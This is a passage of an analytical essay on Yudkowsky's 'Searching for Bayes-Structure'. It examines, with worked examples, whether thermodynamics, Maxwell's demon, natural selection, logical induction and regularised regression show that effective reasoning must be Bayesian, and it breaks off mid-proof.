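# "Searching for Bayes-Structure": Yudkowsky's claim that whatever works must be Bayesian

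## What the 2008 post says

"Searching for Bayes-Structure" is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and artificial intelligence researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published it on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 28 February 2008, according to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, a repost for discussion. Yudkowsky argues that any mind that reaches true beliefs must contain a process that works at least roughly as Bayes's rule prescribes, even if the mind's owner has never heard of the rule. Bayes's rule is the theorem of probability that determines how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. He argues that a mind that reached true beliefs without such a process would break the second law of thermodynamics.

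The post is the last of three that interrupt a longer series on the meaning of words. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* argues that nobody can form accurate beliefs about a thing without observing it, and that observing takes work in the physicist's sense. *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* compares people who pile up clever arguments for believing without evidence to an acquaintance of Yudkowsky's who hoped that enough wheels and gears would produce thrust from nothing. In the LessWrong Wiki's list of Yudkowsky's posts, two dozen essays on words come before these three, and the series then resumes and ends with "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong".

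*Searching for Bayes-Structure*, which the archive Read the Sequences reprints, uses words as its main example. Yudkowsky says philosophers had written at length on the true meaning of definitions, and "all along, it was a disguised form of Bayesian inference". He admits some disappointment that no reader had pointed this out.

### Words as disguised inference

Suppose you reach through a hole in a sealed barrel and pull out eleven blue eggs and eight red cubes. Then you feel another egg. You would presumably guess that it is blue, though nineteen objects are a small sample and don't prove the rule. Yudkowsky argues in *Words as Hidden Inferences* that you stop noticing this guess once the objects have names. If you call the blue eggs "bleggs" and the red cubes "rubes", you feel the egg and think "it's a blegg", which already assumes the colour. The followers of Aristotle did the same with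 Socrates. If being mortal is part of the definition of "human", nobody can call Socrates human until he has died, yet they called him human because of his face and speech, and concluded that he would die.

To see what is Bayesian about this, put numbers on it. An object comes off a conveyor belt and is equally likely to be of kind A (a blegg) or kind B (a rube). Of the As, 90% are blue and 90% are egg-shaped. Of the Bs, 10% are blue and 10% are egg-shaped. You see that the object is blue. Blue is nine times as probable if the object is an A as it is if the object is a B, and this figure, 9 to 1, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes's rule in its odds form is then a single multiplication:

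posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds, before the evidence, are 1 to 1, and the posterior odds, after it, are 9 to 1. If you then notice that the object is also egg-shaped, which multiplies the odds by 9 again, they rise to 81 to 1, so the probability that the object is an A is 81/82, or about 98.8%.

The second multiplication is valid only if colour and shape are independent within each kind of object. Among the As, for example, blue objects must be egg-shaped as often as the others. If every blue object were egg-shaped and every egg-shaped object were blue, seeing the shape after the colour would add no information, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

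The prior counts as much as the evidence, but this is hard to see in an example with even starting odds. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* Yudkowsky imagines a black box that always beeps for the winning lottery combination and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. One beep has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and beeps from two independent boxes have a combined ratio of 16 to 1. But each combination starts with odds of 1 to 131,115,984, so after both beeps its odds of winning are still only 1 to 8,194,749.

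So far we have used the word "blegg" only to sort the object, but it becomes useful when it helps us predict a feature nobody has looked at. Suppose 90% of As and 10% of Bs contain the metal vanadium, and that within each kind this is again independent of the other features. The chance that this object contains vanadium is then 81/82 × 0.9 + 1/82 × 0.1 = 73/82.

| What you have seen | Odds, A to B | Chance of kind A | Chance of vanadium |
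|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| blue | 9 to 1 | 90% | 82% |
| blue, egg-shaped | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 89% |

The evidence bears on whether an object contains vanadium only by indicating which kind of object it is. More signs that it is a blegg can raise the probability in the last column towards 90% but never above it, because even an object known to be a blegg has only a 90% chance of containing vanadium.

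The same example serves for entropy and mutual information, the two quantities on which the post's argument turns. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and Yudkowsky teaches it in *Entropy, and Short Codes* as the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out what state a thing is in. Eight equally likely states take three questions, so the entropy is 3 bits. Four states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 take only 1.75 on average, since half the time the first question settles it. The general formula is

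H(S) = −Σ P(sᵢ) log₂ P(sᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the states sᵢ.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). On the conveyor belt, half of all objects are blue and half are egg-shaped, so colour and shape have 1 bit of entropy each. If they were independent, each of the four combinations would make up a quarter of the objects, and the pair would have 2 bits of entropy. But blue eggs and red cubes make up 41% each, and the two mixed sorts 9% each, so the pair has only about 1.68 bits. The difference, 0.32 bits, is the mutual information between colour and shape. Among bleggs alone, or among rubes alone, learning an object's colour removes no uncertainty about its shape.

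A short piece of algebra in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* links mutual information to Bayesian evidence. Two variables share mutual information exactly when some combination of their values occurs more or less often than the product of their separate probabilities, as blue eggs do at 41% against an expected 25%. Dividing the combination's probability by the probability of one value shows that learning that value changes the probability of the other, which is what a Bayesian means by evidence. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University add that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the variables are independent. So wherever there is mutual information there is Bayesian evidence, and vice versa.

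Yudkowsky explained this example in detail in his next essay, *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*. Statisticians had long used the method in the table above, which infers one central category from the observed features and then uses that category to predict the rest. MIT's *Bayes notes* explain that the method is called Naive Bayes because its assumption of independence is often unjustified. Yudkowsky agrees that the assumption usually isn't quite true, but it makes the calculations easy.

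He had also introduced it earlier without naming it. *Neural Categories* shows two small artificial neural networks for telling bleggs from rubes by five features. One connects every feature to every other, which takes ten connections. The other connects each feature to a single hub marked "category", which takes only five, and the saving grows quickly with the number of features. The second drawing shows no probabilities, but the network computes exactly what Naive Bayes computes if the hub adds up its inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and if the weight on each input is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This works because logarithms turn the rule's multiplication into addition, a form that Yudkowsky (2016) set out at more length in *Bayes' rule*. With the numbers above, blue and egg-shaped each contribute a weight of ln 9, about 2.2. The logistic curve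 turns their total, 4.4, into 0.988, the same 81/82 as before.

On this account a word can be wrong, which is the practical moral of the series. Suppose someone coins "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair. If those traits occur together no more often than chance would predict, and wiggins share nothing else, the word supports no inference and there was no reason to coin it. A single category also cannot capture some patterns. For example, a sea-blue colour and a round shape could each suggest vanadium on their own but always indicate palladium together. Neither of Yudkowsky's two networks represents that easily without extra nodes.

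The account also gives people less reason to argue over what a thing "really" is. In *Disguised Queries*, the sorters learn that 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium instead of vanadium, though they glow in the dark like the rest. Such an object counts as a rube if the sorters want the metal, and as a blegg if they want to know whether it will glow. Yudkowsky thinks that once both predictions are made, there is nothing left to argue about.

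### The four claims

The post quickly generalizes from this one example to all thinking. It makes at least four claims without separating them, though a reader could accept some and reject others.

1. A mind that gains true beliefs has at least one roughly Bayesian process in it.
2. Every part of a mind that helps it find the truth has some Bayes-structure.
3. The structure is always there to be found, and in full.
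4. Knowing that a process is Bayesian, without knowing how, explains almost nothing.

Yudkowsky uses his own term, "Bayes-structure," for whatever in a thinking process agrees with Bayes's rule, though he never defines it formally. The hub network has Bayes-structure because one can say which likelihood ratio each weight stands for.

Yudkowsky illustrates claim 1 with a mind that starts with no mutual information with some system in its surroundings and later has 10 bits, as much as if it had correctly picked out one state from 1,024 equally likely ones. He argues that in between, the mind must have encountered evidence and processed some of it "in the right direction according to Bayes on at least some occasions". Otherwise the mutual information would have come from nowhere, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. He gives two analogies. If a wheel kept turning without being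 plugged in, you would look for a hidden battery. The gnomish helm in his epigraph is a ship-driving device from the fantasy game Spelljammer. It is nearly all bells and whistles, and when it works, it does so because an ordinary small helm is hidden inside.

The claim requires only that a mind contain one Bayesian process. That process may be inefficient, and the rest of the mind may be useless.

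Claim 2 is much stronger, because it covers every part that contributes to finding the truth. Yudkowsky softens it by allowing that the agreement with Bayes may be noisy, and that it may be "only apparent in the context of surrounding processes". The second allowance is needed for parts such as a detector that lights up when an object is egg-shaped. Anyone who studied the detector alone would find nothing in it that looks like a probability. It has a place in a Bayesian calculation only as part of the network, which gives its signal a weight of 2.2.

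Claim 3 concerns what an investigator will find, rather than what a mind must contain. Yudkowsky compares the investigation to a search for the Holy Grail, in which each facet of thinking needs its own quest and every quest that goes all the way ends at the same Grail. It has to be "the entire Grail, without any parts missing", so a vague resemblance to Bayes doesn't count. A search tends to begin, he says, when an investigator takes up some useful mental ability that philosophers have argued about for centuries. At first it does not look Bayesian. Then part of it turns out to have a Bayesian reading, and although some useful work seems to be left over, that turns out to be Bayesian too. In the end the investigator wonders whether the remaining parts do anything. Yudkowsky calls this "the rhythm" and says it is hard to convey to people who have not been through it. He expects readers to object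 by pointing to other methods in their toolbox, such as regularised linear regression, and refers them to his distinction between tools and laws. But he does not say here how the quest would go for regression, or for anything else besides words. Near the end he nonetheless writes that thinking is Bayesian, "as it always is—as it always must be".

Claim 4 is that "it's Bayesian" answers hardly any questions about the mind. Anyone who cannot trace the flow of probability in detail has "nothing but a password", or at best a hint of the form an answer would take. Yudkowsky had already joked about this in *Disguised Queries*, where Susan, the senior sorter at the blegg factory, has heard that the sorting scanner works by Bayes's rule. She does not understand how, but she likes saying "Bayes Bayes Bayes Bayes Bayes." She lacks everything in the worked example above, namely the prior, the two likelihood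 ratios, and the condition that lets you multiply them. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, Yudkowsky also linked the word "Yes!" to a video that has since disappeared. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post traced it to the scene in Monty Python's *Life of Brian* in which Brian tells the crowd that they are all individuals and they agree in unison.

When LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, reread the post on 14 February 2012, a commenter called Shmi asked what "vaguely Bayesian" meant in the sentence behind claim 1. If it means only "extrapolated from previous experience, without doing any calculations", Shmi wrote, then the claim is "vacuously true" and not much of an insight. Shmi asked for someone to explain what more there was to it. The three other comments in the thread are all about updating the wiki.

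## The argument from the second law of thermodynamics

Yudkowsky's first claim, that a mind with true beliefs must be partly Bayesian, rests on physics. Most of the argument is in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, on Read the Sequences. It has five steps:

1. A mind with true beliefs about some system shares mutual information with it.
2. Anyone who has mutual information with a system can use it to turn heat into work.
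3. So a mind cannot gain mutual information for nothing. It has to interact with the system and do thermodynamic work. Otherwise a sealed box could turn warm water into ice cubes and electricity, which the second law forbids.
4. All mutual information is Bayesian evidence, so the mind took in evidence during the interaction.
5. So the mind processed at least some of that evidence in the direction Bayes's rule gives.

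The first four steps hold up fairly well after some repairs. The fifth does not follow from them.

A lucky guess can be true, so step 1 has to be restricted to beliefs that are reliably true. Someone who picks the winner of a match by tossing a coin may well be right, even though the coin shares no information with the match. Mutual information is an average over everything that might have happened, so it measures whether beliefs vary with the facts. Yudkowsky discusses luck in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, also on Read the Sequences, where an imaginary opponent hopes to guess the exact state of a pan of boiling water. He replies that the guess might succeed, but you have to give it an extremely low probability.

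### Maxwell's demon and the Szilárd engine

Step 2 goes back to a thought experiment that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1867. *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2026) quotes Maxwell's letter describing a "very observant and neat-fingered being" who guards a hole between two vessels of gas. The being lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One vessel heats up and the other cools, though nobody has done any work on the gas, and the temperature difference could then drive an engine.

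Yudkowsky shrinks this to a size where one can count the states. Some water is in one of four equally likely states, so it has 2 bits of entropy. The demon's memory also has four possible states and always matches the water, so it has 2 bits as well, and the two share 2 bits of mutual information. Their joint entropy is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 bits. The demon now uses what it knows to move the water into state 1, whichever state it started in:

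M1Y1 → M1Y1
M2Y2 → M2Y1
M3Y3 → M3Y1
M4Y4 → M4Y1

The water ends with no entropy, which in this toy world makes it cold. This breaks no law, because four possible beginnings still lead to four different endings. Physics rules out only processes in which different beginnings lead to the same ending. This is a simple case of Liouville's theorem, that a set of possible states keeps its volume as the states evolve. To cool the water, a demon whose memory did not match it would have to turn four possible states into one.

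Yudkowsky calls the second law a corollary of this theorem, but it doesn't follow that directly. As Kastner recounts, Josef Loschmidt objected in the 1870s that reversible mechanics doesn't explain why entropy should rise more often than it falls. But the theorem does show that the total cannot shrink, and the argument needs only that, not a rise in entropy.

The demon in this example knows the water's state from the start. To account for the entropy involved in having that knowledge, we can add a step before and a step after. In the first, a demon with a blank memory looks at the water, and in the last, it blanks its memory again. All figures are in bits.

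| Stage | Demon | Water | Shared | Passed to surroundings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| memory blank | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| demon has looked | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| water is cold | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| memory blank again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total is the demon's entropy plus the water's, minus what they share, plus whatever has gone into the surroundings.

Leo Szilárd's engine of 1929 relates each bit of information to an amount of energy. A box at temperature T holds a single molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle and checks which half the molecule is in. It then hangs a weight on the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty side. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings and does kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. When the demon removes the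 partition, the box is back in its original state and the cycle can start again. A demon that did not know which half was empty would hang the weight on the wrong side half the time.

### Where the cost falls

If the cycle ended there, the engine would run on heat from a single reservoir forever, which the second law forbids. Some step must therefore produce entropy, and physicists have long disagreed about which. Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor attributed the entropy to measurement, which they thought must use up at least some light. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, attributes it to erasing memory. Copying unknown data into a blank memory is reversible, since one can undo it by subtracting the original again, so in principle it need not increase total entropy. This matches the first two rows of the table, where 2 bits of mutual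 information appear while the total stays the same. But to use the memory again, the demon must merge several memory states into one. By a principle that Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, the surroundings must then gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to get around this with a demon that never erases an unknown bit. It runs one program when its memory reads "left" and another when it reads "right". The "right" program ends by switching the memory back to "left", and the bit it resets is known because that program runs only when the memory reads "right". Bennett answers that both programs then return to the same first instruction, so two states of the machine become one. That is erasure, even if neither program contains an explicit instruction to erase.

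Yudkowsky mentions the dispute only in brackets, where he says the distinction between measuring and erasing is "just a matter of words and perspective". He is right about the total. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, proved that measuring and erasing together require work of at least kT times the mutual information (in natural units, where one bit is ln 2), and that neither has a minimum of its own. But how the work is split between them depends on the hardware. In their example, the memory is a box with a movable wall, and the "0" side takes up a fraction t of the volume. If t is 1/2, measuring requires no work and erasing requires kT ln 2, as Bennett says. If t is 4/5, erasing requires no work and measuring requires kT ln 2.

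So step 3 is wrong about a single observation, which a mind with a blank memory may make without producing entropy, but right about a mind that has to keep observing. The blank memory is itself a stock of low entropy, which the mind uses up. Kastner disagrees with Bennett and argues from quantum uncertainty that measuring always produces entropy, which would only help Yudkowsky's argument. Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker's view would weaken it, since Kastner reports that they think a working demon is compatible with physics.

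The other half of step 3, that the mind has to interact with the system, is easier to defend. If the two evolve separately, each by reversible laws, their individual entropies and their joint entropy stay constant, and so does their mutual information. The interaction can be indirect, however, as when someone learns the result of a match from a newspaper.

### Reading the evidence backwards

Suppose a sensor shows the correct face of a fair coin 90% of the time. One mind believes the sensor, and another always believes the opposite. The coin has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each mind's belief. For the trusting mind, the two ways of being right have probability 45% each and the two ways of being wrong 5% each, which gives a joint entropy of 1.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. For the contrary mind, the probabilities of being right and wrong are swapped,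 which leaves the joint entropy unchanged. Both minds therefore have the same mutual information with the coin, even though the trusting mind is right 90% of the time and the contrary mind only 10%.

The contrary mind has gone from no mutual information to half a bit, just as the mind in Yudkowsky's example goes from none to 10 bits. It interacted with the coin, saw evidence and broke no law of physics, but it moved in the wrong direction every time. So step 5 fails if all we know about the mind is how much mutual information it has.

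Yudkowsky could reply that he was talking about a mind "arriving at true beliefs", which the contrary mind does not do. That is fair, but he then restates the argument in terms of mutual information alone, and only the restated version is connected to the second law. A mind can be reliably wrong without violating any physical law, and someone who knew how it erred could use it as a very good sensor.

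Photographs raise a different problem. Exposed film has a great deal of mutual information with the scene it recorded, and it acquired that information through interaction, as step 3 requires. But it has no prior, weighs no hypotheses and draws no conclusions. If exposing film counts as "vaguely Bayesian", then so does the formation of every footprint and tree ring, and Shmi's complaint is justified.

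What the step needs is a premise about accuracy, and the Szilárd engine suggests one. Suppose the demon learns which half the molecule is in from a sensor that is right 90% of the time. It should not let the partition travel all the way, because when the sensor is wrong this would mean crushing the molecule into no space at all. Suppose instead that it stops the partition when the favoured side fills a share of the box equal to the demon's confidence in that side. If the demon has confidence q in the side the sensor shows, the average work per cycle is

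kT × [0.9 ln(2q) + 0.1 ln(2(1 − q))]

| Confidence in the side the sensor shows | Average work, in units of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% (the contrary mind) | −2.00 |
| 50% (ignores the sensor) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% (Bayes's rule) | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.32 |
| 99.99% | −0.33 |

The best confidence is the Bayesian posterior, which yields work equivalent to exactly the 0.53 bits of mutual information. The contrary mind has the same information but loses energy by acting on it. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*. Among devices that waste as little energy as possible, the work a device extracts from a stream of data rises linearly with its model's log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that data). Choosing the device that extracts the most work therefore means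 choosing the model of maximum likelihood. That choice involves no prior, so it is only part of what a Bayesian would want.

The missing premise is that the mind's probabilities, taken at face value, predict the world better after the evidence than before, as measured by the log score. With this premise, step 5 holds for the coin. A mind that starts at 50% and moves the wrong way, or does not move, does not improve its score on average, so any mind that does improve must have moved the right way at least some of the time. But this conclusion follows from what it means for a prediction to be accurate, and the proof no longer uses the second law. The conclusion is also weak, since any confidence between 50% and about 99.9% improves the average score.

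Physicists at Simon Fraser University have built an engine that can store energy without Bayesian inference if its measurements are precise enough. In *Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements*, Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2022) held a bead 4 micrometres wide in water with a laser trap and measured its position every 20 microseconds. Whenever the bead jiggled upwards, they raised the trap, so that random motion slowly lifted the bead. A naive version of the engine used only the latest measurement. A Bayesian version combined it with all the earlier ones and a prediction of how the bead would move. The two did equally well when the bead's natural jiggling was more than ten times as large as the measurement noise. When the jiggling was less than about 0.7 times the noise, only the Bayesian version could store energy.

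The naive engine failed because large upward jumps are rare and noise is common, so an apparent jump was usually noise. In Bayesian terms, it ignored the prior. Yudkowsky could fairly add that the naive engine worked when measurements were clean because the raw reading then almost equals the Bayesian estimate. That is evidence for Bayes as a standard of performance, but both engines obeyed the second law, even when the naive one did not work.

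### Beliefs that evolution built in

When the post first appeared, a commenter offered a different counterexample. Evolution might build true beliefs into a brain, because animals with badly wrong beliefs die. The brain would then grow according to its genes and have an accurate picture of some part of the world without having inferred any of it. Another commenter replied that natural selection is itself a kind of Bayesian inference, in which gene frequencies are the probabilities and fitness is the likelihood.

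The match is exact in the simplest model of selection. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, sets the two formulas side by side. If a fraction xᵢ of a population is of type i, with fitness fᵢ, and the average fitness is f̄, then the next generation has

xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄

while Bayes's rule for a hypothesis Hᵢ and evidence E is

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

Suppose a population of beetles is half green and half brown, and 90% of the green ones but only 10% of the brown ones survive each winter and breed. The odds in favour of green are 9 to 1 after one winter and 81 to 1 after two, the same as for the blegg.

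Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes that natural selection is Bayesian inference. Others treat Bayesian inference as a special case of selection. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, calls Bayesian updating "an extra simple case" of the replicator equation. Harper agrees, because an animal's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, whereas a hypothesis's likelihood does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. Aggression, for example, helps when most rivals are timid and may be ruinous when they are not.

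*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) points out that the equation also assumes that there is no mutation and that the population is infinite, so no type ever dies out by chance. With mutation added, the dynamics no longer take the form of a Bayesian update. Instead, they correspond to the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, a standard model for tracking something that changes unseen. Iacovacci credits this result to *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017). I don't think this counts heavily against the Bayesian reading, since the Bayesian bead engine also alternates between predicting and correcting.

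A more serious objection is that many processes that involve no inference obey the same equation. Iacovacci describes it as a general law of proportional growth. If someone puts money into several savings accounts with different interest rates, each account's share of the total will follow the equation exactly, though nobody would say that the accounts are learning which rate is highest. Iacovacci also offers a rival statistical reading of evolution, in which each mutation is a small experiment, with the mutant offspring as the treated subject and its parent as the control. Evolution's fit to the Bayesian description is less impressive if it also fits such a different one.

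Even if selection is inference, the population did the inferring. The commenter's point was about the brain, which still received its beliefs ready-made. Selection also favours whatever leaves more offspring, and a false belief can do that, such as the belief that every rustle in the grass is a snake. The reply does rescue step 3, because the brain's information about the world reached it through ancestors who lived or died according to what the world was like.

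### Mathematical knowledge

Yudkowsky set aside knowledge of logical truths. "In thermodynamics," he wrote, such knowledge "does not count as negentropy," the resource that the demon uses up, and he added that he was still working out the formalism. Mutual information explains the exclusion. The 87,653rd digit of π could not have been different, so it has no entropy, and nothing can share information with it. A person who works out the digit has learned something, but the gain by this measure is zero. The calculation also need not have a minimum energy requirement, since Bennett notes that one can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input.

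Ordinary probability theory also cannot represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation that someone has not yet done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the same digit. Suppose it is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, a statement is never more probable than what it implies. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

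Garrabrant and colleagues' solution is a market in which each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders buy and sell. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Their algorithm meets this condition by combining more and more traders into one and setting prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain by trading.

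Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far too long to run. For each new input, a trader can watch the prices of the three shares, one for each output. If the prices add up to noticeably more than $1, the trader can profit by selling one share of each, because only one of the three pays $1. If this opportunity kept coming back, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices must eventually add up to about $1, even while nobody knows which output is right. Similarly, if there is no quick way to predict a very distant digit of π, the market's probability that the digit is a 7 approaches about 10%.

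Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor has conditional probabilities that approximately obey Bayes's theorem. This partly supports Yudkowsky's hunch that Bayes is present wherever reasoning works, in a case his thermodynamic argument could not cover. But the algorithm finds its probabilities by balancing traders, and the agreement with Bayes is a consequence. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor would still qualify as one if every price were set to zero on the 23rd day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

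### What survives

For beliefs about the physical world, the argument does establish the moral of the first post, that nobody can be reliably right about a thing unless it affects their belief through some channel. The channel may run through a newspaper, a photograph or a million generations of ancestors.

Physics barely constrains what a mind does with the evidence it receives. At room temperature, one joule meets the minimum energy requirement for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A mind could waste almost all of its evidence, or interpret it backwards, and stay well within that limit. Showing that it must handle evidence as Bayes's rule prescribes requires examining how well its methods predict.

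## Finding Bayes in methods that do not look Bayesian

Statisticians have worked through regularised linear regression, the example that Yudkowsky left open. Whether it supports him depends on what "has Bayes-structure" means. It could mean any of these:

- The method computes a posterior, as the hub network for bleggs does.
- The method's output approximates a posterior, whatever happens inside. The naive bead engine did this when its measurements were clean.
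- Some prior exists under which a Bayesian would have given the same output.

If a method computes a posterior, its output matches one, and if its output matches a posterior, some prior justifies it. Neither implication holds in reverse, so the claim gets easier to satisfy and less informative further down the list.

A method can match a posterior's best guesses without having that posterior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a small example with two unknown coefficients and a single noisy observation that they add up to 1. Under a bell-shaped prior, the posterior has one hump, centred on a half for each coefficient. Under a prior that expects most coefficients to be zero, it has two humps, because one coefficient is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but the observation doesn't show which. Both posteriors have the same average, so they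 give the same best guess for every new case. For the difference between the two coefficients, that guess is 0, but the first posterior puts most of its probability near 0 and the second puts most of it well above or below 0.

### Ridge regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome by giving each input a coefficient. With many inputs and little data, the coefficients that fit best mostly fit noise, so regularised versions penalise large ones. Ridge regression penalises the square of each coefficient.

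The simplest case has one coefficient, β, measured directly four times. The measurements average 2 and the noise has variance 4. Ridge picks the β that minimises

Σ(yᵢ − β)² + λβ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at β = Σyᵢ / (4 + λ), so a penalty of 4 gives 8/8 = 1.

Now take a Bayesian whose prior for β is a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 1. The average of four measurements has variance 4/4 = 1, so the prior and the data get equal weight, and the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and 2. That is also 1. It's no coincidence. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

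−Σ(yᵢ − β)²/8 − β²/2

and multiplying this by −8 gives exactly what ridge minimises, with λ = 4. In general the ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

This example supports Yudkowsky's claim. The Bayesian reading explains why shrinking coefficients helps, since large ones were improbable to begin with, and also when it will hurt. Using a single penalty amounts to expecting all coefficients to be of similar size, so someone who measures one input in millimetres and another in kilometres should rescale them first.

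But ridge matches only the posterior mean. The Bayesian also has a posterior variance of 1/2, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, while ridge gives a single number. Many users also choose the penalty by trying several and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. If that penalty were 12, the estimate would be 0.5 and the matching prior variance 1/3, though nobody held that prior beforehand. A Bayesian can reply that when there are many coefficients, the data show how large they tend to be, so the user is learning the prior.

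The same arithmetic shows how easy it is to find a prior that justifies a single estimate. If someone sees the four measurements and estimates that β is 50, a prior centred on 98 with variance 1 justifies the estimate, since 50 is halfway between 98 and 2. It is harder to find one prior that justifies a method's answers to all possible data. With normal noise, for example, no prior can justify an estimate that falls when the measurements rise. But that holds only if the likelihood is fixed too. The mind that always disbelieved its sensor is Bayesian if it thinks the sensor is wired backwards. Shmi's complaint of vacuity is fair if the likelihood can be chosen as freely as the prior.

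### The lasso

The lasso penalises the absolute size of a coefficient instead of its square. It minimises Σ(yᵢ − β)² + 2λ|β|, which in this example moves the average towards zero by λ/4, stopping at zero. With λ = 4, an average of 2 becomes 1, as with ridge, but an average of 0.8 becomes exactly 0. An input with a coefficient of zero drops out of the model, so people use the lasso to select a few inputs from thousands.

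The lasso also has a Bayesian reading. Its estimate is the mode, or highest point, of the posterior under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The posterior mode and mean coincide for ridge but not for the lasso.

| Estimate | Measurements average 2 | Measurements average 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (no penalty) | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ridge, which is the mean and mode under a normal prior | 1 | 0.4 |
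| Lasso, which is the mode under a Laplace prior | 1 | 0 |
| Mean under the same Laplace prior | 1.16 | 0.39 |

Someone who really held the Laplace prior would give no probability to a coefficient of exactly zero, because the prior is continuous.

The difference becomes drastic with many coefficients. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, proved that when every coefficient is truly zero and the penalty has its usual size, nearly all of the posterior's probability lies far from the truth. Suppose there are 10,000 coefficients, all zero, each measured once with noise of variance 1. With the usual penalty of √(2 ln 10,000), or about 4.3, the lasso will most likely set every coefficient to exactly 0. Under the corresponding Laplace prior, the posterior typically puts each coefficient a few tenths away from 0, for a total Euclidean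 distance of more than 30 from the true answer.

Castillo and colleagues call the full posterior "a useless object". The prior has to be narrow enough to push most coefficients to zero and wide enough to allow for the few large ones, and it cannot be both. They attribute the lasso's success to the geometry of the mode, "not to the Bayesian connection". *Nearly optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (2017) adds that, by one standard measure of distance, this posterior does not converge on the truth as data accumulate.

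In Yudkowsky's account, someone searching for Bayes-structure in a method ends up wondering whether the leftover non-Bayesian parts do anything. In the lasso, the leftover part is keeping only the peak of the posterior, and this is the step that sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

A Bayesian can say that this search stopped at the wrong prior. Castillo and colleagues study a better one, which gives each coefficient a real chance of being exactly zero and a wide distribution in case it isn't. The posterior under that prior finds the right coefficients about as fast as the lasso and gives sensible uncertainties too. The lasso's output may be a quick approximation to this posterior, which would give a Bayesian explanation of why the lasso works. In practice, though, Castillo and colleagues relied on the non-Bayesian theory of the lasso, borrowing conditions from it to prove that their posterior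 behaves well. Computing such posteriors was also feasible only for up to some thousands of inputs when they wrote, far fewer than the lasso could handle.

In *Bayesian Workflow*, the statistician Andrew Gelman, himself a prominent Bayesian, warns that giving Bayesian interpretations to non-Bayesian methods can mislead, though it can also show when a method will apply. His example is the lasso. He thinks that seeing it as regression with a particular prior is some help but doesn't make it a Bayesian method, because in high dimensions the mode is usually a poor summary of a posterior. Yudkowsky offers regularised regression as something that will turn out to be Bayesian underneath. Ridge regression supports his view, but the lasso, another form of regularised regression, supports Gelman's view that the Bayesian reading can miss why a method works.

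### Ordinary least squares

Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so in the example it gives 2. It is unbiased, which means that over repeated samples its estimates average out to the true value, whatever that value is. The LessWrong post *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, which a self-described frequentist published in 2025, points out that no proper prior can produce such an estimate. (A proper prior is one whose probabilities add up to 1.)

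The proof is short. Call the estimate d, and suppose the prior has a finite variance. If d is the posterior mean, then β averages d given the data, so E[βd] = E[d²]. If d is also unbiased, then d averages β given the truth, so E[βd] = E[β²]. The average squared error is therefore

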